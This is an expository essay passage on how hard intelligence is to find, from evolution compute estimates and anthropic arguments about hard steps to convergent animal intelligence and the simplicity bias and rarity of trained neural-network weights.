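The paper's inputs give 10^34 at the low end, a thousand times more than the printed 10^31, though the high end matches. The printed figure may subtract the three orders of magnitude for simplified models twice. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that repeating evolution directly is far out of reach. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second, and commodity computers were gaining an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would take about 100 years to reach 10^31 operations per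 second and 120 to reach 10^34.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used a similar estimate to forecast when AI might have effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out the calculation, which assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one did about 10^4 operations per second, as many as a nematode worm. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations. Cotra used this "evolution anchor" as a soft upper limit on the computing needed to train such an AI and gave it a 10% weight in the forecast.

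The corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is almost the same as Cotra's estimate. It is 10^34 operations per second for a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds), or about 3 × 10^41 operations in total. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Cotra assumed far more animals with far smaller brains.

### What the estimates leave out

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains. Shulman and Bostrom note that a programmer would also have to simulate the physical environment that evolution already had. Sempere (2022) makes this objection to Cotra's figure in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to calculate how much computation the environment would add but made little progress, partly because nature didn't produce the environment by computation.

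The computation needed depends greatly on how realistic the environment must be. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's upper limit may be far too low, and Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate of 10^60 operations for simulating the whole Earth at the molecular level. Shulman and Bostrom think this much realism is probably unnecessary. An artificial environment could test reasoning directly, without reproducing the weather or the chemistry of digestion. Robots in the real world would not need a simulated environment, but they might take millions of years to repeat the important stages of evolution.

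Energy provides a check that doesn't depend on the number of animals. Ahuja and Schmidt describe Ege Erdil's calculation that all the sunlight Earth received could power 10^45 operations at the physical limit of efficiency. They replaced that limit with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 operations, and with that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. Both results were meant as upper limits but are slightly below Cotra's figure of 10^41, so her figure is probably not a serious underestimate of what brains alone have computed.

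### How much an engineer could save

An engineer who used evolution to design an AI wouldn't need to repeat all of this work. Computers run on electricity, so the engineer could skip evolving cells that extract energy from food. Much of natural selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Selection often worked against larger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature, and because an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn.

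Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways to make the search more efficient. An engineer could reward intelligence directly and order the tests by difficulty, which would create a smoother slope. Humans might also notice when the search was stuck on a local peak and change the method. Software could learn to avoid mutations that have always been fatal, which evolution keeps producing, and could judge many designs from a short test instead of simulating every animal's whole life.

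Learning within a lifetime might save even more. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a brain that changes its connections twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while its genes pass through selection once. The comparison is rough, since updating a brain is quite different from changing a population's genes. But an engineer who trains a network directly can use the much faster process from the start.

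Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* says that engineers' main advantage over evolution is theory, planning and foresight. Engineers have built supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, which would be relatively hard for evolution to create. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that better algorithms have recently made AI training about three times as efficient each year, or roughly ten times every two years. This is only indirect evidence of how much less computation an evolutionary search could come to need, because the gains are in training neural networks.

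Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the total saving and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. At the corrected low end of their range, a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would need a saving of 16 orders to finish in a year. A saving of 5 or 10 orders would leave the project hopeless, while 25 would make it feasible on an ordinary laptop. At the high end, the supercomputer would need about 12 years even with a saving of 25 orders.

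These figures also hold only if one run of evolution is enough. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate that correcting for unusual luck on Earth could raise the compute required by up to six orders of magnitude. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard scenario, the correction would be about a thousand orders of magnitude, far more than any of these reductions in compute could offset.

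## What our own existence and other clever animals show

Whether one run of evolution would be enough to produce intelligence depends on how lucky Earth was. Several authors have argued that producing intelligence can't be very hard, since a blind process produced it here. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people can probably produce it too before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such arguments need the further premise that what evolution achieved on Earth was not extraordinarily hard for it to achieve.

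Our own existence doesn't straightforwardly support this premise, because of an observation selection effect. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. This is true in the Non-hard scenario and also in the Hard one, where this happens on only one living planet in 10^1000. Similarly, a journalist who interviewed only lottery winners would find that they had all bought winning tickets, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million. Moravec's comparison with flight avoids this effect, because people could presumably have evolved on a planet where nothing flew.

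### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

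Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which raises its probability to 100/101, or about 99%.

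Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. You would then start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number favours heads by the same factor, so you end up giving each outcome a 50% probability.

The two positions differ enormously on the evolution of intelligence. SIA favours the Non-hard scenario by a factor of 10^1000, because that scenario would produce 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the biological evidence made the Hard scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as the other, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't Hard. But SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible intelligence, since it counts only observers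 whose evidence matches ours. Intelligence took billions of years to appear on our planet, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers might have such evidence.

On SSA with a reference class such as "evolved intelligent beings", our existence favours neither scenario, because everyone in the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Other facts about Earth can still be evidence. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers. Observers can exist without echolocating animals, so finding such animals on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

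The main objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher, which Neal (2006) describes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and the other implies about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times as likely. Almost no experiment could change this philosopher's mind, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or committed fraud is much greater than one in a trillion.

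SSA leads to the doomsday argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If 200 billion humans ever live, a random human has a one in 200 billion chance of having your place in the order of births. If 200 trillion ever live, the chance is a thousand times smaller. So SSA seems to imply that you should consider early extinction much more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests. Neal calls this absurd, mainly because the result changes with the reference class and nothing we believe about the world determines which class is correct. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a defence of SIA, claims that every rival view has to accept the doomsday argument.

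### Conditioning on all the evidence

Neal proposes abandoning both assumptions and updating on everything you know, which he takes to be the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere in the universe. A universe with more observers is more likely to contain such a person, so the results usually agree with those of SSA and SIA combined. Neal accepts favoring the theory with more observers when two theories disagree about how common intelligent life is in a universe of a given size. When they disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks the presumptuous philosopher case allows no clear conclusion.

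Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, consider Neal's method too generous to theories on which life is common. A woman who had spent her whole life in a cell could use it to become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They add the condition that she is a random pick from all the observers who exist. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them has her exact memories is proportional to M, and the chance of picking her is then 1/M. M cancels, which leaves a factor equal to the probability that the universe contains any observers at all:

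1 − (1 − q)^N

where N is the number of suitable planets and q is the chance that observers arise on any one of them. If there are a million suitable planets, our existence is strong evidence against a q of one in a billion, but it doesn't help us choose between one in ten thousand and one in two.

By this formula, observers are likely in the Hard scenario only if the universe is enormous. With 10^80 living planets, the chance of any observers is about 10^−920, so our existence would favour the Non-hard scenario by a factor of about 10^920. With many more than 10^1000 living planets, observers are practically certain to exist in both scenarios, and our existence favours neither. Squark's appeal to luck assumed an infinite universe, which cosmologists haven't ruled out. On this view, anyone who accepts a universe that large has to look for evidence in the history of life on Earth.

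### Carter's argument from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter made an influential argument from that history in 1983. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and in about a billion years the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. Our evolution therefore took almost as long as the whole period in which Earth can support such life, although evolution depends on mutation and selection, and the length of that period depends on nuclear fusion in the Sun. Unrelated timescales seldom agree this well. As an example, *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) notes that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides (1.3%) have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year.

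Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence typically takes much less time to evolve than a star lasts, we should probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically takes about as long as a star lasts, that match is an unlikely coincidence. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, but any that do must produce them before their star makes the planet uninhabitable. Carter preferred the third possibility and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

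He suggested that evolution has to pass through a few hard steps, each with an expected waiting time much longer than the habitable period. Suppose that n such steps must happen in order within a period of length T. Once step i becomes possible, it happens at a constant rate λᵢ, so its expected waiting time is 1/λᵢ. The probability density of a particular set of waiting times t₁, …, tₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ)

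Since every expected wait is far longer than T, each exponential is close to 1 for any wait that fits into the period. The density is therefore about λ₁ × … × λₙ for every sequence of waits that finishes in time, so all such sequences are about equally likely. The steps are spread out like n points dropped at random on a line of length T.

We can find the average gap between them by placing n + 1 random points on a circle of circumference T. The points divide the circle into n + 1 arcs, and by symmetry each has an average length of T/(n + 1). If we cut the circle at one of the points and straighten it, we get a line with n random points and n + 1 gaps. Each gap, including the time left after the last step, therefore averages T/(n + 1).

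This result doesn't depend on the rates, so the hardest steps don't take longer than the others on planets that succeed. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by guesswork. The expected times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about people who open all five. In one such success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable, but the 100-hour lock looks just like the one-hour lock, as would a lock with an expected time of a million years.

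On Earth, T is about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1 billion remain. Setting T/(n + 1) equal to 1 billion gives n = 4.5, or four or five hard steps. Carter originally assumed that life could continue until the Sun was about 10 billion years old. Since about half that time has passed, the formula gives n = 1, and he proposed one or two steps. After climate models indicated that less time remained, he revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

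The single gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period can't determine n, the number of steps, precisely. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis in which up to 12 steps fit within a 95% confidence interval. If 1.1 billion years remain, all n steps happened in the first 80% of the habitable period, which has a probability of 0.8^n. That is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven and 7% for twelve, but only about two in ten billion for a hundred. The model therefore rules out intelligence having needed hundreds of extremely unlikely steps.

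The hard-steps model also limits how much luck our recent ancestors can have had. If there were five hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, the other four would fall at random in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those four happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is then about one in 190. The model is compatible with a single hard step in that time, which is all that Squark's two-module theory requires.

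The timing of the steps provides almost no information about how improbable they were. The chance of completing them all is about λ₁ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!. If each of five steps has an expected wait of ten times the habitable period, about one planet in 12 million succeeds. If each has an expected wait of a million times the period, about one in 10^32 does. Successful planets have the same average timetable in both cases.

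### Estimating the waiting times

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate these expected waits from the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including all animals and plants), the origin of sex and the origin of human intelligence. For each transition, their prior allowed expected waits from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years, with equal probability for each factor of ten. They updated on the dates and corrected for the selection effect by dividing by the probability that every transition would happen in time.

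The dates are good evidence against very short waits, since a transition that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected wait of a few million. But because of the correction, they provide no similar evidence against very long waits. Once the expected wait is much longer than the habitable period, making it a thousand times longer makes the observed dates hardly any less likely. The table shows how much probability the model assigns to an Earth-like planet having more than a 1% chance, or more than a one in 10^12 chance, of completing the listed transitions.

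| Transitions in the model | Better than 1%, before the dates | Better than 1%, after the dates | Better than 1 in 10^12, after the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

These figures depend heavily on the prior. After the dates rule out short waits, the prior still spans about ten orders of magnitude above a billion years, and nearly all of those waits are far too long for success to be likely on a planet that lasts five billion years. If the longest possible wait in the three-transition model were 40 billion years, 10% of the probability would fall on planets with a better than 10% chance of success.

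Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unrealistic because a transition might need a rare combination of features all at once. Their prior therefore includes the possibility that evolution had no series of gradual improvements to follow, which is the main point in dispute. They acknowledge that accepting SIA would also reverse the result, but they think SIA has unacceptable consequences elsewhere.

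Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model makes predictions that astronomers can check. Red dwarfs are small, common stars that last around a trillion years, so life on a planet orbiting one would have far more time to complete a series of hard steps. If such planets were as habitable as Earth, observers should be at least 10,000 times more likely to evolve on one than on a planet with Earth's lifespan. Since we orbit the Sun, the researchers predict that something makes red dwarf planets unsuitable for complex life.

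If intelligent life is extremely rare, the reason may have little to do with intelligence. The improbable steps might be the origin of the genetic code and the merger of two microbes into the first complex cell, neither of which a programmer has to repeat. The steps that matter for the claim that intelligent programs are hard to find are those that made brains better at thinking, and most of these presumably came after the first nervous systems.

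### Oxygen instead of luck

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there were no hard steps. Carter could think of no reason why our arrival should have been delayed, so he rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues argue that geologists can easily think of a reason for the delay, since Earth was unfit for people for most of its history.

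The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these events is 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the formula gives for five steps in 5.5 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This even spacing is weaker evidence for hard steps than it may seem, because the formula describes averages and five random points are usually much less regular. The shortest of their six gaps averages about 150 million years and the longest about 2.2 billion. Some authors had also treated roughly even spacing as a requirement for hard steps, which makes it less surprising that the popular candidates have it.

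When an evolutionary step apparently happened only once, biologists usually infer that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations, one of which is that the step happened several times but only one lineage survived. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Scientists know of only three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned that this step happened twice.

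The other explanation is that the first lineage to take a step prevented others from repeating it. Newly formed life, for example, would have had to compete with microbes that were already well adapted. Photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

In Mills and colleagues' account, oxygen is also the main cause of delay. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level didn't stabilise near today's until about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's level, and open fires need about 88%. Humans could therefore have lived reliably on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis existed, the rise in oxygen may have been only a matter of time.

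They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative leaves part of the coincidence unexplained. Even if oxygen controlled when people could appear, that doesn't explain why it took a large fraction of the Sun's lifetime to accumulate, rather than a hundredth of that time or a hundred times as long. They accept that on other planets oxygen may accumulate faster, more slowly or never. If it seldom accumulates in time, its rise on Earth was itself a hard step. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should then be rare on Earth-like planets, which astronomers may eventually be able to check.

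Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen hypothesis, in which the last two transitions couldn't begin until conditions were suitable. This made short expected waits more probable, but the probability that a planet has less than a one in 10^12 chance of producing intelligence was still over 60%. This result, too, is largely due to the broad prior. The oxygen account therefore weakens Carter's inference from timing but doesn't show that the steps were easy.

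Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture instead that the two great obstacles are the genetic code and symbolic language. Language is the one that would matter most to engineers trying to build intelligence. A code is useful only to something that can interpret it. Genes specify the machinery that reads them, so the code and its interpreter had to become established together. Language may have presented a similar difficulty, since a new word is useless if nobody else understands it.

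This would explain why crows and elephants are so intelligent but have no civilisation. It would also fit the timing, which allows one hard step since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. But it is a conjecture, supported by a game-theoretic analysis rather than by evidence about how often animals fail to develop language. A group that shares ten words can benefit from an eleventh, so language may have evolved through many small successes. Linguists disagree about whether it arose gradually or suddenly. Either way, engineers can use existing human languages instead of waiting for one to evolve.

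### Intelligence outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, but not that any other lineage did. Clever animals that evolved separately are therefore evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, even for someone who accepts SSA. Shulman and Bostrom discuss three examples.

| Animals | When they last shared an ancestor with us | Some of their abilities |
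|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, learning tool use from others, deceiving thieves about where food is hidden |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors |

A captive crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, though nobody had trained her to. The octopus is a more striking case, because the ancestor we share with it was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from that creature.

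Repeated evolution of a trait rules out very long expected waits, which timing alone can't. If an event has an expected wait of β years, the chance that it happens again within τ years is 1 − e^(−τ/β), which is about τ/β when β is much larger than τ. Suppose the change from a simple worm to an animal that learns and uses tools had an expected wait of a trillion years. The chance of a second, independent occurrence within 560 million years would then be about one in 1,800. With a wait close to those in the Hard scenario, it would be effectively zero. This change evolved at least twice, so it can't have required extraordinary luck each time.

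The hard-steps model weakly supports the same conclusion. If there were five hard steps and human intelligence was the last, there is about a 59% chance that none of the other four happened in the last 560 million years.

### Brain circuits and brain size

Two species that behave similarly may have inherited the important parts of their brains from a common ancestor rather than evolved them separately. Birds and mammals are the best-studied case. Much of a mammal's cortex has six layers of neurons, while most of a bird's forebrain consists of clusters of neurons, yet both contain circuits that process sights and sounds similarly. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared the development of these circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. They found that the corresponding neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain, which suggests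 that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.

The separation is not complete. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues reported in the same year that birds have most of the same types of inhibitory neurons (which reduce other neurons' activity) as mammals and reptiles, but that many excitatory neurons (which increase it) have diverged. Similar circuits therefore seem to have evolved twice, partly from the same components. This is evidence that more than one arrangement of neurons works, but not that neurons are easy to evolve.

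If intelligence increased steadily with brain size, human intelligence might require little more than a larger version of an existing brain. Two studies provide some support for that premise. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species and found that those with larger brains did better, and that absolute brain size predicted performance better than size relative to the body. In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave a puzzle box to carnivores from 39 species and found instead that relative brain size predicted success.

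Counting neurons resolves some of the puzzles. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but its pallium, the part that corresponds roughly to our cortex, has around 1.2 billion neurons. That is similar to the number in the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is much heavier than a raven's. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, but nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who pioneered these counts, has argued that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

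These findings favour a path of small improvements, since evolution has added neurons many times. But they are correlations between species and don't show that growth alone would make a chimpanzee's brain human.

### What convergence can't rule out

Octopuses and crows may think in ways that don't extend to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are no use for most other tasks. If the animals' thinking is limited in this way, the ease with which evolution produced octopuses shows little about how hard it is to produce people.

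All these animals may also owe their intelligence to the same unlikely event in a distant common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, and those of humans, octopuses and flies have very different structures. But they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, including PAX6, all inherited from a common ancestor. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses and people might likewise have had some obscure feature that made intelligence possible and was extremely unlikely to evolve. Nervous systems are an obvious candidate. Some biologists think comb jellies evolved theirs independently, but comb jellies never developed brains, so this would show only that nervous systems can evolve twice.

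The timing of evolution gives no evidence against one version of this possibility. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most designs can never support human-level intelligence, and the first design to appear fills every niche in which a better one could arise. Most planets would then be stuck with an inadequate design from early on. The few that happened to start with a good one would have no long delay in their history to show that they had been lucky.

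The animals also share an environment. Older compilations of fossil skulls suggest that the largest brains relative to body size hardly grew during the age of the dinosaurs and started to grow after an asteroid ended it 66 million years ago. If clever land animals could appear only after a disaster of about the right severity, crows, elephants and people all benefited from the same accident. It is less clear why it would have helped octopuses. An engineer would not need such an accident, because luck with asteroids or geology has no bearing on how hard an intelligent program is to write.

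The most serious limit of this evidence is that no second species has reached the human level. The biologist Ernst Mayr considered this strong evidence that such intelligence is improbable, because only one of roughly 50 billion species had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that an outcome can be likely if many paths lead to it, even when each path is unlikely. Dolphins have had large brains for their size for at least 15 million years without developing technology, though flippers are poorly suited to making tools.

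The absence of a rival is weaker evidence than Mayr thought, because the first species to develop technology can prevent others from following. Humans spread across the world within about 100,000 years, which is very little time for a competitor to evolve, and may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. Observers would therefore usually find themselves alone on their planet whether the step from an ape's intelligence to ours was easy or extremely hard. Mills and colleagues add that tool use, problem solving and several other parts of human intelligence exist in other animals to a lesser degree. But we can't determine how much luck that last step took from either this convergence or the lack of a second human-level species.

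## What trained neural networks show about how easy intelligence is to find

Engineers now search for capable programs themselves and can count their failures as well as their successes. This evidence also avoids the observation selection effect, since people would exist whether or not anyone could train a useful machine. Most of the search is among neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones.

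### From random weights to functions

Each setting of a neural network's weights makes the network compute some function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied how many settings lead to each function. The paper used a small network with 7 yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output, which has about 2,000 weights. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3.4 × 10^38), and the network can compute almost all of them.

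The researchers drew the weights at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions had been equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the hundredth most common about 0.011%. Ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10^−10, but if the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

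The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and measured the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if the string can be compressed by finding repeated segments. They used this as a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. A general theorem puts an upper bound of about 2^(−aK + b) on a function's probability, where K is its approximate complexity and a and b are constants for the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network is biased, so they needed the experiment to show that this one is.

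The rule that k essential bits give a density of at least 2^(−k) helps explain the bias. If the last neuron adds a large enough constant to its total, the network outputs "yes" for every input, and nearly all the other weights can take any value. A patternless list of 128 outputs restricts many weights at once, so far fewer settings produce it.

### A built-in Occam's razor

A preference for simple functions is useful only if it is strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that in ordinary networks the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which almost exactly cancels this growth. So random weights are about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

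A slightly weaker preference for simple functions would be much less effective. If the probability of each function of complexity K fell as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of all functions of that complexity would grow as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 120 would then together be about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference explains why networks do well on new cases. They used networks in which larger random starting weights weaken the preference, because small differences in the input grow from layer to layer and make the output more erratic. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the rest. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the other inputs. The standard network did much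 better than that when the target was simple. The network with large starting weights did clearly worse than the standard one on simple targets, although it still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets.

The researchers found the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, where larger starting weights led to more mistakes on new images. When they deliberately mislabelled a quarter or half of the training digits, which makes the target function more complex, the standard network lost much of its advantage.

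A prior of about 2^(−K) resembles Solomonoff's, but the two give very different weights to a cipher's keystream. A short program generates the keystream, so Solomonoff's prior gives it substantial weight. A compression program finds no repeated segments in it and rates it as highly complex, so the 2^(−K) prior gives it little weight. The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured favours regularities that are easy to detect, and other regularities are of little use to a learner on feasible hardware.

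### Training by guessing

If simple functions fill most of the space of weights, a network might do well on new cases even if its weights come from random guessing. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies all the training images correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. They report that with few training examples, this method is about as accurate on new images as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method.

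The network had more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets contained between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Chiang and colleagues also showed that some settings of the same network's weights classify every training image correctly but get all 10,000 test images wrong, though random guessing seldom finds them. The comparison with SGD holds only between networks with similar training loss. SGD usually reaches a lower loss than guessing and performs much better overall.

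The training sets were tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of labels. A learner with no helpful bias needs about 2^32 guesses, or 4 billion, to match 32 yes-or-no labels, and about 2^64 to match 64. For larger sets, the researchers switched to methods that improve one network step by step without calculating slopes. These methods also did about as well as SGD, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't directly show what happens under blind guessing.

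*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that guess and check still works with a different loss function, but fails with an architecture (the fixed formula that the weights plug into) designed to have no preference for simple functions. The preference for simple functions therefore comes from the architecture. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by some of the same researchers as the Occam's razor study, compared random sampling with ordinary training. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks from different random starting points and counted how often each function appeared. They report that, to a first approximation, the frequencies agree with those from random sampling. Whether this holds for very wide and deep networks is still an open question, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025).

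Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem that connects the rarity of a fit with its accuracy. Suppose random weights match all m training examples with probability 2^(−k), and a learner picks at random among the weights that do. With confidence 1 − δ, its expected error ε on new cases satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (k × ln 2 + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

For 10,000 examples, k = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 6.8%, even though weights this good are as rare as one in 10^301. If the labels were coin tosses, k would be about 10,000 and the bound would be 50%, which is no better than guessing. So very rare weights can still be reliable, as long as k is small compared with the number of examples.

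### How rare a trained network is

Modern networks are far too large to find by guessing. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would give a network whose predictions differ from the trained model's by no more than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) on average.

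Scherlis and Belrose's method resembles estimating the area of an island by measuring the distance to the shore in random directions from a point inside it. They start from the trained weights, pick a random direction and find how far they can move before the network's behaviour changes too much. In 31 million dimensions, making every distance 1% longer makes the volume about 10^134,000 times as large. A few unusually long directions can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random directions usually miss them. They use information from the training algorithm to measure long directions more often. This greatly improves the estimate, but they say its accuracy is still unclear.

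Comparing the estimate with the size of the model's file suggests how much the result depends on the way probability is assigned to the weights. One in 10^360,000,000 corresponds to about 1.2 billion essential bits. Storing 31 million weights at 16 bits each takes about 500 million bits, so setting each bit by coin toss would have a better chance of producing the model than the estimate gives. Part of the difference may come from the method's tendency to underestimate volumes. The starting distribution also makes large weights very improbable, and training can produce weights far from their starting values.

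The estimate also covers only networks that behave almost exactly like this one. Others may predict text equally well in a different way, and some are the same network with its neurons reordered. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be rearranged in about 10^2,568 ways without changing what the network computes, but factors of this size are negligible beside 10^360,000,000.

Scherlis and Belrose found that this volume shrinks as a network trains. They also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in two ways, once normally and once with a reward for failing on a separate set of images. The second network fit its training data but did worse on new images and ended with a smaller volume. This is consistent with the idea that solutions that generalize well are more common than solutions with the same training loss that generalize poorly, although both are vanishingly rare among all settings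 of the weights.

### Why gradient descent finds rare settings

Despite those odds, gradient descent reached the trained Pythia model in 143,000 updates. Each update calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation does this calculation for all 31 million weights together, using only a few times the computation of running the network once, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take 31 million runs.

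An artificial example shows how little rarity matters to a search of this kind. Suppose each of a million weights must be within 0.01 of its correct value, which can lie almost anywhere between −1 and 1. Random guessing succeeds about once in 10^2,000,000 tries. If the loss is the sum of the weights' squared errors, the gradient gives the error of each weight separately, so gradient descent can correct all of them at once. If each step removes a tenth of every remaining error, every weight is close enough after 51 steps.

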